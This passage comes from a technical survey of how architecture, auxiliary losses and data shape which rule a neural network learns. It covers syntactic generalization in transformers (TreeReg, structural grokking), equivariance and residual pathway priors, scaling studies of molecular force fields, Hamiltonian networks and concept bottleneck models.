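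Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found evidence for this kind of explanation by changing the sentences rather than the loss. They trained transformers on every word, with 50 random seeds for each version of the data. Some of the statements the network has to copy have a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in *my unicorn who doesn't sing does move*. When the data contained no copied statements, or only those with the relative clause at the end, none of the 50 seeds learned the intended rule. Most seeds learned it when every copied statement had a relative clause between the subject and its verb.

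Qin and colleagues argue that a clause at the end of a sentence leaves the subject next to its verb, so a network can predict the verb from the word before it. A clause in the middle can separate the two by any number of words, which makes tracking the sentence's structure the more economical way to predict what follows. The extra prediction terms therefore select the intended rule only if the text to be predicted includes sentences with a clause between the subject and verb, but they don't require parses.

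### Two rules in one network

Training time matters as well. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that transformers began to follow the intended rule only when trained far beyond the point at which they had mastered the ordinary test set, a delay they call *structural grokking*. Models of intermediate depth did best. This suggests that the earlier negative results for transformers came partly from stopping too soon. Training time cannot be the whole explanation, because Ahuja and colleagues gave all their objectives for the question task the same 300,000 steps, and most still failed.

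To find out what happens during the delay, Ahuja and colleagues looked for parts of the network that followed one rule or the other. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, and their model had 48 heads in total. They froze the weights and trained a switch for each head to keep it or turn it off, with a penalty on the number of heads kept. They did this at step 15,000 of the model's training, when the whole network scored 30% on the generalization set, and used three targets for the switches.

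| Target when choosing heads | Score on the generalization set |
|---|---|
| Fit the training data | 23% |
| Fit 100 examples from the generalization set | 100% |
| Fit the training data and get those 100 examples wrong | 0% |

The subnetwork that scored 0% still got every ordinary test example right, which matches the unintended rule. Choosing heads in an untrained network gave 25% on both test sets, which is chance with four auxiliaries. Choosing heads alone therefore cannot produce either rule.

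A subnetwork for the unintended rule could be found from about step 6,000, and one for the intended rule from about step 9,000, when the whole network scored only 5%. Both remained until the end of training, although the whole network came to follow the intended rule more often. A good score on the generalization set therefore does not show that the network has lost the unintended rule.

Disambiguating data had a stronger effect. Ahuja and colleagues supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fit only the intended rule. The network then scored perfectly within a few thousand steps, and they could not find a subnetwork for the unintended rule, even after trying 128 search settings. Adding examples that fit only the unintended rule had the opposite result. However, not every model fits the picture of two competing subnetworks. When the model had one attention head per layer,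 the search found no subnetwork for either rule, though the whole network scored about 70%.

Competition between rules may also explain why results differ so much between seeds. Qin and colleagues varied the proportion of copied statements with a clause in the middle and recorded each run's score on the generalization set every 2,000 steps. In some runs the score settled, always at either 0% or 100%, whatever the proportion. In others it kept swinging and ended somewhere in between. Data dominated by one type of statement usually led to one rule, while mixed data produced more unstable runs and split the stable ones between the two rules. All the runs looked the same on the ordinary test set. An average such as 76% can therefore combine models that always follow the intended rule with models that waver or never follow it.

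### Which rule is simpler

Moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule, so a simplicity bias should favour it. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this changes when the model must predict whole sentences, because the relevant comparison is then between complete grammars. They tested this on choosing a verb form, a task for which they could write the competing grammars by hand.

A *context-free grammar* builds phrases from smaller phrases, and theirs made each verb agree with its subject. A *regular grammar* produces a sentence word by word from left to right, and theirs made each verb agree with the most recent noun. They also included a grammar that lists every sentence pattern in the data and a one-state grammar that allows any type of word to follow any other. They compared the four grammars using Bayes' rule, adding each grammar's log prior to its log likelihood. The prior is lower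 for grammars with more phrase types and rewriting rules, because each is another choice with a probability below 1. The likelihood measures how well the grammar fits the sentence patterns in the training data, all of which are compatible with both agreement rules.

| Grammar | Log prior, 120 patterns | Log likelihood, 120 patterns | Sum, 120 patterns | Sum, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
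| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the context-free one, by 23 units of log likelihood. But it needs 63 rewriting rules, compared with 38 for the context-free grammar, because it cannot reuse one description of a noun phrase in different places. Its log prior is therefore 252 units lower, so the context-free grammar's combined score is 229 units higher. With only 12 patterns, the one-state grammar scores best, though it contains neither agreement rule.

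Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from each set behaved accordingly. Those trained on 120 patterns almost always produced the verb form that agrees with the subject, while those trained on 12 did so about half the time, showing no preference. A model could also get a perfect score on the main verb by making every verb agree with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues therefore scored all the verbs in each sentence, and the models did far better than the 33% this strategy would get.

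Two datasets are a small basis for a general account, and the match does not show that the transformers contain anything like these grammars. Qin and colleagues' results on the question task also fit the account, however. When the copied statements had clauses in the middle but fewer than 5 distinct parse trees, models memorised the patterns they had seen and applied the intended rule only to those. Training was unstable with between 5 and 20 trees, and reliably produced the intended rule with 50 or more. However, when 99% of the copied statements had no clause in the middle, more variety in the remaining 1% led models to settle on the unintended rule.

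### A penalty computed from parse trees

Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, added an auxiliary loss, TreeReg, that uses parses directly. A network that computes along a parse tree builds its vector for *the yaks* from those two words alone. TreeReg pushes an ordinary transformer to make its vector for a phrase similarly independent of the words before it.

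A language model reads from left to right. At each word j, a chosen group of attention heads produces a vector hⱼ, scaled to length 1, that summarises the sentence up to that word. To compare two such vectors x and y, TreeReg removes from x the part that lies along y:

orth(x, y) = x − (x·y)y.

The length of what remains is √(1 − (x·y)²). This is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if they lie along the same line. The *span contextual independence score* of the words from i to j adds two of these lengths:

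SCIN(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖.

It is high when the vector at the end of the span points in a different direction from both the vector just before the span and the one just after it. At the edges of a sentence, where a neighbour is missing, the corresponding length counts as zero.

A parse says where each phrase divides into two smaller ones. TreeReg scores every possible division of the words from i to j, with q as the last word of the left part:

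s(i, q, j) = SCIN(i, q) + SCIN(q + 1, j).

If the parse divides the phrase after word p, the loss for that phrase is

l(i, j) = log Σ exp s(i, q, j) − s(i, p, j),

where the sum runs over all possible q. This is the usual loss for a classifier that has to pick the correct division from the available ones. Adding it up over all the phrases in the parse gives L_TR, and the model trains on

L_LM + αL_TR,

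where L_LM is the language modelling loss. The weight α plays the part of λ, and Nandi and colleagues generally set it to 1.

Take the phrase *by the yaks* in *my zebra by the yaks swims*. The parse divides it into *by* and *the yaks*, and the only alternative is *by the* and *yaks*. Suppose first that the cosine between every pair of vectors is 0.6. Every length is then 0.8, both divisions score 3.2, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose that training has changed the cosines to these values:

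| Vectors after the words | Cosine | Length that remains |
|---|---|---|
| *by* and *zebra* | 0 | 1 |
| *the* and *by* | 0 | 1 |
| *yaks* and *by* | 0 | 1 |
| *the* and *zebra* | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *yaks* and *the* | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| *swims* and *yaks* | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two divisions now score

- *by* / *the yaks*: (1 + 1) + (1 + 0.8) = 3.8
- *by the* / *yaks*: (0.8 + 0.6) + (0.6 + 0.8) = 2.8

and the loss falls to log(e³·⁸ + e²·⁸) − 3.8, or about 0.31.

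The loss for this phrase can't fall below about 0.05, because the gap between the two scores is at most 3. Reaching that gap would require the vectors after *zebra*, *the* and *yaks* to lie along one line. Such vectors would be of little use for predicting the next word, so the language modelling loss discourages them. In a model that Nandi and colleagues trained with TreeReg on news text, the average score was 1.29 for real phrases and 0.98 for other spans. Without TreeReg, the averages were 0.66 and 0.65, so the plain model barely distinguished phrases from other spans by this measure.

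### Results on questions and tense

For the question and tense tasks, Nandi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on every word for 500,000 steps. An automatic parser supplied the trees. They applied TreeReg to two of the eight heads in the second layer, once every 20 steps. The table gives means and standard deviations over four seeds on the generalization sets, scored by the first word for questions and by the target verb for tense.

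| Task | Model | Score | Step at which the score settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Plain | 42.1% ± 15.4 | 460,000 |
| Questions | TreeReg | 99.6% ± 0.7 | 43,000 |
| Tense | Plain | 47.2% ± 16.7 | 427,000 |
| Tense | TreeReg | 90.4% ± 6.3 | 391,000 |

The gain on questions is large and consistent across seeds, and it appears more than ten times sooner. The gain on tense is also large, but training is hardly any faster. The finished model takes plain text as input, so it cannot get the answer from the parse of the output, as the tree network might have done for questions.

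The plain models are a weak baseline, however. Ahuja and colleagues' language models averaged about 76% on both tasks with fewer training steps. Depth affects the result, and their models had six layers for questions, but both groups used four for tense. Nandi and colleagues also used weight decay, which DuSell and Cotterell found generally weakened the tendency to follow the intended rule. Whatever the cause, TreeReg's advantage on questions would be about 24 points against the stronger baseline, rather than 57.

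### The same penalty on ordinary text

Nandi and colleagues next trained 16-layer models on 42 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of parsed news text. They compared TreeReg with three designs that also learn from parses. In Parsing as Language Modelling (PLM), an ordinary transformer generates brackets along with the words. Transformer Grammars also restrict attention according to the parse. *Pushdown Layers* (2023) introduced layers that track each word's depth in the parse so far and use it to bias attention.

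The table includes scores on BLiMP and SyntaxGym, another set of grammar tests. SyntaxGym checks whether a model gives particular words a lower probability where the grammar makes them less expected. The table also gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. The scores for the three rival designs come from the earlier work on pushdown layers.

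| Model | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, same news source | Changes the network | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 72.2 | 71.9 | 21.6 | No | No |
| PLM | 75.1 | 80.2 | 29.8 | No | Yes |
| Transformer Grammars | – | 82.5 | 30.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Pushdown layers | 75.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 | Yes | Yes |
| TreeReg | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.3 | No | No |

Pushdown layers score better than TreeReg on all three measures, so the reasons to choose TreeReg are efficiency and convenience. A model trained with TreeReg has the same structure as a plain one and runs at the same speed. Training takes about 25% longer if TreeReg is applied every tenth step to a quarter of the heads, and at least some of the text must also be parsed. Parsing only 1% of the text still raised the SyntaxGym score above the plain model's.

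As a control, Nandi and colleagues replaced the parses with random trees. The SyntaxGym score fell to 71.8, against 71.9 for the plain model, so the whole gain on that test depended on correct structure. On BLiMP, random trees still gave 73.4, nearly half of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues' bracket models had fallen well below their plain model when given wrong trees. TreeReg's result may be milder because it is a soft constraint, but random trees also lack the learnable pattern found in trees that always branch one way.

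Because the penalty is separate from the main loss, the two can use different texts. The main loss could then use web text, which is hard to parse, while the penalty uses text that is already parsed. But when Nandi and colleagues used different texts with TreeReg, the model got worse at predicting text. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and applied TreeReg to the parsed news text. Its grammar scores rose, from 69.4 to 73.7 on SyntaxGym, but its perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed collection of news text, also rose 24%, from 331.5 to 411.1.

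They suspect that the model had never learned to represent news text properly, so TreeReg was shaping poor vectors. When they included one batch of news in the language modelling loss for every 20 batches of Wikipedia, the perplexity was 50.8 with TreeReg and 53.2 without it. In the worked example, only the language modelling loss kept the vectors useful for prediction. If that loss is not computed on the parsed sentences, little counteracts the penalty on their vectors.

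TreeReg also helped less when the model had already been trained on a lot of text. Nandi and colleagues further trained Sheared Llama, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the news text. Adding TreeReg raised its SyntaxGym score by 1.6 points, from 83.9 to 85.5, compared with 8.1 points for the model trained from scratch.

A final experiment with Sheared Llama tested a known shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *The man does not own a mammal* implies that he does not own a dog, but *The man does not own a dog* does not imply that he owns no mammal. A model that ignores *not* gets both wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning on a large inference dataset lowered Sheared Llama's score on a test of such pairs from 50.3% to 1.9%. With TreeReg, the score fell only to 43.5%. The penalty prevented most of the damage, but since the score still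 fell, there is no sign that the model learned to handle negation.

### Penalising and rewarding syntactic attention

An earlier experiment shows that a loss can encourage grammatical structure without improving grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. During ordinary training, some of its attention heads come to focus on words that are grammatically linked, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues added the term

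λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the linked pairs in an automatic parse and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises this kind of attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | GLUE | BLiMP |
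|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout lowered the grammar score, which suggests that BERT needs it to learn grammar. Rewarding it did not raise the grammar score and made the model worse at everything else. This result may depend on how Chen and colleagues' term differs from TreeReg. Their term rewards attention to linked words in absolute terms, so a model can always increase the reward by attending to them more. TreeReg compares alternative ways of dividing a phrase and does not constrain most heads. No experiment has compared the two terms in the same model.

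The timing of the penalty also mattered. A brief penalty at the start slightly improved the loss on missing words, though this advantage faded with longer training. A longer penalty prevented syntactic attention from ever emerging in the usual sudden way, even after Chen and colleagues removed it. The models performed worst when the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, while they were partway through adopting a different strategy. The final λ was zero in all these cases, so the differences came entirely from the path training took. The formula L + λR describes only which solution has the lowest total loss, so it doesn't capture the effect of that path.

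### Whether the parse must be built into the network

The 2020 experiments suggested that learning the intended rule reliably required both correct parses and a network whose computation follows them. TreeReg casts doubt on the need for a special network. An ordinary transformer trained with TreeReg reached 99.6% on questions and 90.4% on tense, close to the tree network's medians of 99% and 94%, and needed no parses after training. TreeReg still needs correct parses during training, but it uses them in the loss rather than in the architecture.

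Ahuja and colleagues' results are the stronger challenge to the need for parses, because their models saw none and some seeds still followed the intended rule every time. Parses seem to make results more reliable. TreeReg's scores on questions varied by less than a point between seeds, while results from language modelling alone ranged from consistent success to frequent failure.

None of these comparisons isolates the penalty from the other changes since 2020. McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the output alone, while Nandi and colleagues trained transformers on every word and for an unusually long time. Nandi and colleagues report accuracy only on the first word of each question, so their 99.6% can't be compared with the tree network's 69% on whole questions. They ran the random-tree control on news text but not on the question task. Training the same transformer with and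 without the loss terms for the input, and with correct parses, random parses or no parses, would separate the effects of the objective and the penalty.

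## Symmetry built into the network or encouraged by a penalty

The tree networks and TreeReg needed a parse of every sentence they learned grammar from, because nobody can write English grammar as one equation. Some rules in physics are easier to specify. For example, rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. A network trained on molecules that all face the same way could fit them perfectly without obeying this rule, because none of the examples show that direction doesn't matter. Designers can impose the rule through the architecture or encourage it through the loss, and several experiments compare the two.

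### Equivariance and weight sharing

Let f be a network, x an input and g a transformation, such as a rotation by 90 degrees. The network is *equivariant* to a set of transformations if

f(gx) = g f(x)

for every g in the set and every input x. Transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming its output. If the network outlines tumours in a scan, rotating the scan rotates the outline. Some outputs should not change at all, such as a molecule's energy or the label "cat". The g on the right then does nothing, and the property is called *invariance*.

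Weight sharing can enforce equivariance exactly. Take an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and let g be the mirror reflection that swaps them. A linear layer with two outputs has four weights:

- first output = ax₁ + bx₂
- second output = cx₁ + dx₂

For the mirrored image, the first output becomes ax₂ + bx₁. Equivariance requires this to equal the original second output, cx₁ + dx₂, for every image, so c = b and d = a. The layer then has two free weights, each used twice. A network that stacks such layers and applies the same nonlinear function to every output between layers is also equivariant. No values of a and b break the mirror symmetry, so the architecture excludes non-equivariant functions entirely.

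Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, give the general condition on a layer's weight matrix W:

ρ_out(g)W = Wρ_in(g) for every g,

where the matrices ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe how g acts on the layer's inputs and outputs. These equations are linear in W, so a computer can solve them and find every permitted layer. When the transformations are shifts of an image, convolutions are solutions.

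Building a symmetry into a network excludes only the rules that break that symmetry. A mirror-symmetric network could still sort mail by the colour of the envelopes. Building in a symmetry the task does not have can also exclude the right answer, as when a network invariant to all rotations has to tell a 6 from a 9.

### Learning every orientation from a few

Suppose the problem really has the symmetry, so that the right answer for gx is gy whenever the right answer for x is y. Rotations preserve lengths, so an equivariant network's error on a rotated example is

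‖f(gx) − gy‖ = ‖g f(x) − gy‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖.

If rotational symmetry is built into a network, its error on a rotated example equals its error on the original, whatever its weights are. Data from one orientation therefore determine how well the network does on all the others.

Wang (2026) proved a version of this for networks that predict how a system will change, in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*. In small experiments, Wang trained networks on a limited range of orientations, such as a quarter turn, and tested them on the rest. The error of ordinary networks rose by a median factor of 12.7 in a two-dimensional task and 17.2 in a three-dimensional one. The factor for equivariant networks was 1.00. Training the ordinary networks on rotated copies covering every orientation reduced their factor to between 1.06 and 1.46.

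The equation guarantees a constant error, which may still be large. Wang's equivariant network in three dimensions had a relative error of about 0.43, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Larger ordinary networks fitted the training orientations at least as well. The proof already implies the factor of 1.00, so measuring it mainly confirms that the code is correct. The ordinary networks' failure is more informative, because they could have learned the symmetry but did not.

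### Softer ways to encourage a symmetry

*Data augmentation* applies a random transformation to each training example and its target. This takes almost no extra work and produces disambiguating data, because a rule that treats one direction as special will fail on the rotated copies. Like weight sharing, it requires the designer to know the symmetry.

A penalty on the *equivariance error* adds λ times the average of ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖² to the loss. For the two-pixel layer and its reflection, with independent pixels of mean square 1, that average is

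2(a − d)² + 2(b − c)².

The penalty is zero for every equivariant layer, so it does not penalise the intended rule. Penalising only w₂ had the same advantage in the two-feature model. But training evaluates the penalty only on a sample of inputs, and a large network may satisfy it on those inputs while violating the symmetry on others. Glowacki used a penalty of this kind in particle physics.

*Residual pathway priors*, which Finzi and colleagues introduced, relax the architecture itself. Each layer computes

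Wx = Ax + Bx,

where A must satisfy the weight-sharing condition and B can be any matrix. The loss includes the penalty

‖A‖²/2σ_a² + ‖B‖²/2σ_b²,

usually with σ_a much larger than σ_b, so that the network uses B mainly for whatever A cannot explain. The part of W that respects the symmetry has a prior variance of σ_a² + σ_b², because both paths can supply it. The part that breaks the symmetry has a variance of only σ_b². In their experiments on physical systems, Finzi and colleagues set σ_a² to 100,000 and σ_b² to 1. The ratio of the two variances is then about 100,000, and it plays the same role as c in the two-feature model.

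### When the symmetry is exact, approximate or wrong

Finzi and colleagues compared this design with an exactly equivariant network and an ordinary one on two physics tasks, one about moments of inertia and one about a double pendulum. They ran each network ten times in three conditions.

- With an exact symmetry, the residual design did about as well as the equivariant network.
- With an approximate symmetry, which they created by adding effects such as wind on the pendulum, it did better than both rivals.
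- With a wrong symmetry, it did about as well as the ordinary network, while the equivariant network failed. For the inertia task, they required the network to respect every transformation that preserves volume, including stretches that do change the answer.

Finzi and colleagues also tried the design with a convolution as A and a fully connected layer as B. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, which suit convolutions well. The other tasks use tables of numbers, which they arranged in grids as if they were images.

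| Network | CIFAR-10, % wrong | Energy, squared error | Fertility, squared error | Pendulum, squared error | Wine, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 37.6 | 0.39 | 0.049 | 4.65 | 0.66 |
| Residual pathway | 12.6 | 0.73 | 0.060 | 4.25 | 0.69 |
| Convolutional | 12.0 | 1.34 | 0.076 | 4.63 | 0.79 |

On photographs, the soft preference gave nearly all the benefit of the constraint. On three of the four tables, it performed between the other two, so the wrong preference may have hurt performance slightly. However, the energy results varied by 0.4 to 0.5 between runs, more than the gap between the residual and fully connected networks.

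Applying the method takes more knowledge than its flexibility suggests. To use it on simulated robots, Finzi and colleagues had to label every number in the robot's state as a velocity, a joint angle, an orientation or something else, a process they describe as error-prone. With the method, the relative error after 100 predicted steps fell from 3.9% to 2.75% for a swimming robot but rose from 16% to 20% for a four-legged one.

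### Whether the advantage lasts at scale

A network with enough data and compute might learn a symmetry without help, and equivariant layers are often slow. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, moved away from its predecessor's equivariant layers. According to *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), the system's designers found no benefit from equivariant architectures and relied on data augmentation instead. The developers of a system for generating molecular shapes made the same choice. These decisions concerned whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of symmetry.

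Brehmer and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They simulated 400,000 scenes of rigid objects falling and colliding, and trained networks to predict where each object would move next. One network was a standard transformer and the other was a transformer equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. They varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and fitted the lowest achievable loss L as a function of compute C:

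- standard: L = 1.03/C^0.268
- equivariant: L = 0.14/C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss was about half as large throughout. By these formulas, its advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the factor could be constant.

In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute and reduced the number of distinct examples. The standard transformer fell further behind as the data shrank. Augmentation closed this gap when training repeated each example thousands of times, but made no difference when the network saw each example once. This may help reconcile the results with AlphaFold 3's design. Speed may also help explain that design, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time.

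Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces for 34 million molecules. All four pass messages between nearby atoms. Loss falls as a power of compute, and the table gives the exponent.

| Network | Geometric information it uses | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
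|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | Relative positions, with no symmetry constraint | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More complex quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave a network to learn symmetry on its own, especially at large scale. But three of the four networks have the symmetry built in, and the exponent differs most among those three. Going from no constraint to the simplest equivariant network adds only 0.03 to the exponent, while going from that network to eSEN adds 0.23. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from richer geometric features, not from excluding asymmetric rules. Equivariance may still help indirectly by giving designers a way to build such features.

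The two studies' results also differ in some details. Brehmer and colleagues found that adding parameters reduced the loss faster in the standard network than in the equivariant one, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the opposite. According to Brehmer and colleagues' fits, extra compute should go mostly to longer training for the standard transformer and mostly to a bigger model for the equivariant one. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fits, every network should split extra compute about equally between training length and model size. The tasks and architectures differ too much to tell which results are more general.

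### Penalties on molecular force fields

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to get the benefit of symmetry from the loss. They trained the unconstrained network with an added term, weighted at λ = 1, that measured its prediction error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The added term did not change the compute exponent. Processing six versions of every molecule took six times the compute, so at equal compute the loss was about 29% higher than without the term. This experiment tests only one penalty, which amounts to data augmentation. They also tried penalising the network's response to very small rotations, but could not keep training stable.

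*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) used a different auxiliary loss, which did better than augmentation. The loss trains a transformer so that a second, learned network can predict how rotating a molecule changes the transformer's internal representation. With a million training molecules and 14 million parameters, the average force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained with augmentation. With four million molecules, the auxiliary loss still gave lower force errors, but the two methods were about equal on energy.

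Very large ordinary networks can come close to the symmetry without a special loss. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) compares a plain transformer with a billion parameters to an eSEN with 6 million, both trained with the same total compute. The transformer ran faster despite its size, and its measured consistency under rotation averaged above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. This result does not provide the guarantee that Wang proved, because the average can be high even if the symmetry fails for some molecules.

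Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, give a reason for caution about all these exponents. They trained an invariant, an equivariant and an unconstrained network on between 10,000 and 1.16 million crystal structures, selected in ten different ways. Within a single architecture, the data exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on the selection method. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results, the data exponent was 0.31 for the unconstrained network, 0.39 for EGNN and 0.75 for eSEN. The difference between the unconstrained network and EGNN is smaller than the variation Keane and colleagues got from the choice of data alone, while the difference between the unconstrained network and eSEN is somewhat larger.

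Keane and colleagues also found that their equivariant network usually did better than the invariant one, but did worse with 10,000 structures chosen to balance the chemical elements or formulas. This result is an exception to the common view that equivariance helps most when data are scarce.

These scaling studies measure how efficiently a network learns, and they do not reserve particular orientations for testing. They are therefore weaker evidence than Wang's experiment about which rule a network adopts when several fit the training data equally well.

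### Which assumption helps in Hamiltonian networks

An architecture often builds in several assumptions at once, and the useful one may not be the one its designers had in mind. Hamiltonian neural networks predict the motion of physical systems such as pendulums. The network learns an energy function H of the positions q and momenta p, and the laws of mechanics turn it into motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

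H stays constant along any path that follows these equations, and researchers commonly attributed the networks' good predictions to this property. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation against others in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* by comparing Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly. They scored predictions over periods 20 times longer than those used in training.

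Energy conservation did not explain the difference, because at the same level of prediction error the two kinds of network violated conservation of the true energy about equally. A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned H, which need not match the system's true energy. Training constrains only the slopes of H, and small errors in slope can add up to large errors in energy.

Gruver and colleagues next tested the *symplectic* property, a condition on the motion that holds exactly when some energy function generates it. They added it to neural ODEs as a penalty,

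‖(J·DF)ᵀ − J·DF‖²,

where F is the predicted rate of change, DF is its matrix of derivatives, and J is a fixed matrix that exchanges positions and momenta with a change of sign. Even the best penalty weight brought almost no improvement.

Most of the gain came from a simpler assumption, that position changes at the rate given by velocity. Many Hamiltonian networks have this built in, so they only have to learn the acceleration. When Gruver and colleagues built the same assumption into neural ODEs, they performed nearly as well as Hamiltonian networks. A gap remained for pendulums described by joint angles, where the formula for energy is much simpler than the formula for motion. The gap disappeared for spring pendulums in ordinary coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complex.

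The unnecessary assumptions hurt performance on simulated robots, which gain energy from motors and lose it through contact with the ground. Hamiltonian networks fit even the training data poorly and did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot tested. Neural ODEs with only the velocity assumption did best.

*Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) combines methods of imposing the assumption that energy splits into a kinetic and a potential part. A loss term that encouraged the split became redundant once the architecture guaranteed it.

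### A penalty against a projection layer

Liao (2025), in *Tree-Preconditioned Differentiable Optimization and Axioms as Layers*, compared a penalty with a hard constraint, using a rule from economics. A random utility model describes a population in which each person has a fixed ranking of the options and chooses the highest-ranked one available. This restricts the choice probabilities. For example, if 60% of people choose tea over coffee, no more than 60% can choose tea when juice is also available.

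With eight options there are 1,024 probabilities to predict, one for each option in each possible menu. Liao trained two networks on 256 examples. The first had the loss

‖ŷ − y‖² + 50·(violation of the rules),

where ŷ is the prediction and y the target. The violation term adds up the squared amounts by which ŷ breaks the inequalities or fails to sum to 1 within a menu. Liao chose the weight of 50 by trying several values. The second network had no penalty but ended in a *projection layer*, which replaces the raw output with the nearest set of probabilities that obeys all the rules. Gradients pass through this layer, so the rest of the network learns with the correction in place.

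The penalised network's violations fell on the training examples but remained high on new ones. The projected network's violations were about 10⁻¹⁶ on both, which is rounding error. Its test error was also orders of magnitude lower.

The setup favoured the projection layer in two ways. Liao generated the targets by projecting another network's outputs onto the same permitted set, so the constraint was certain to be correct and the projected network had the same form as the source of its data. Liao also applied the penalty only to the 256 training inputs. The penalty's violation term does not depend on the targets, so Liao could have computed it on any number of unlabelled inputs, which might have reduced violations on new examples. The experiment shows that a network can satisfy a penalty on a few examples and still violate the constraint on others, but it does not show how well a penalty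 can work.

### Why symmetry suits a hard constraint

Designers can write a symmetry as an equation before they see any data, and use the equation to derive every layer that obeys the symmetry. They can also check the finished network without labels by transforming an input and comparing the outputs. The rules of rational choice have the same advantages. The intended rule for sorting letters lacks them, because no equation separates networks that sort by the text from networks that sort by the envelope.

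The real problem may not obey the equation. Gravity, for example, makes one direction special, so a scene of falling objects is not symmetric under all rotations. Brehmer and colleagues made the symmetry exact again by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotating that direction along with the scene. Glowacki faced a harder case, in which the underlying particle interactions obey Lorentz symmetry, but detectors and the software that reconstructs collisions distort it in ways that are difficult to supply as an input. A penalty is safer there because it lets the network depart from the symmetry where the data do.

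## Networks forced to predict through human-named concepts

Designers who cannot write the intended rule as an equation may still be able to name the features it should depend on. Birdwatchers identify a species by features such as wing colour and beak shape, and radiologists grade arthritis by bone spurs and the width of the joint space. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts such features, called concepts, and then predicts the label from the concepts alone. A cue that is not one of the concepts, such as the background of a photograph, should then not affect the predicted label.

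### One bottleneck, three ways to train it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an ordinary network into one of these models by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict its concept. Every training example therefore needs concept labels c as well as an input x and a label y. If g is the part of the network up to this layer and f is the part after it, the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training g and f.

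| Training | Loss for g | Loss for f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_concept(g(x), c) | L_label(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_concept(g(x), c) | L_label(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λL_concept(g(x), c) | The same sum |

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions and can adjust for their errors. In joint training, g's outputs can also change to reduce f's errors.

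The joint version combines an architectural constraint with an auxiliary loss. Whatever the value of λ, the architecture limits f to one number per concept as its only information about the input, while the loss encourages those numbers to represent the named concepts but doesn't guarantee that they will. The model approaches an ordinary network with one narrow layer as λ approaches zero, and the sequential version as λ grows without bound.

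### Bird species, knee X-rays and changed backgrounds

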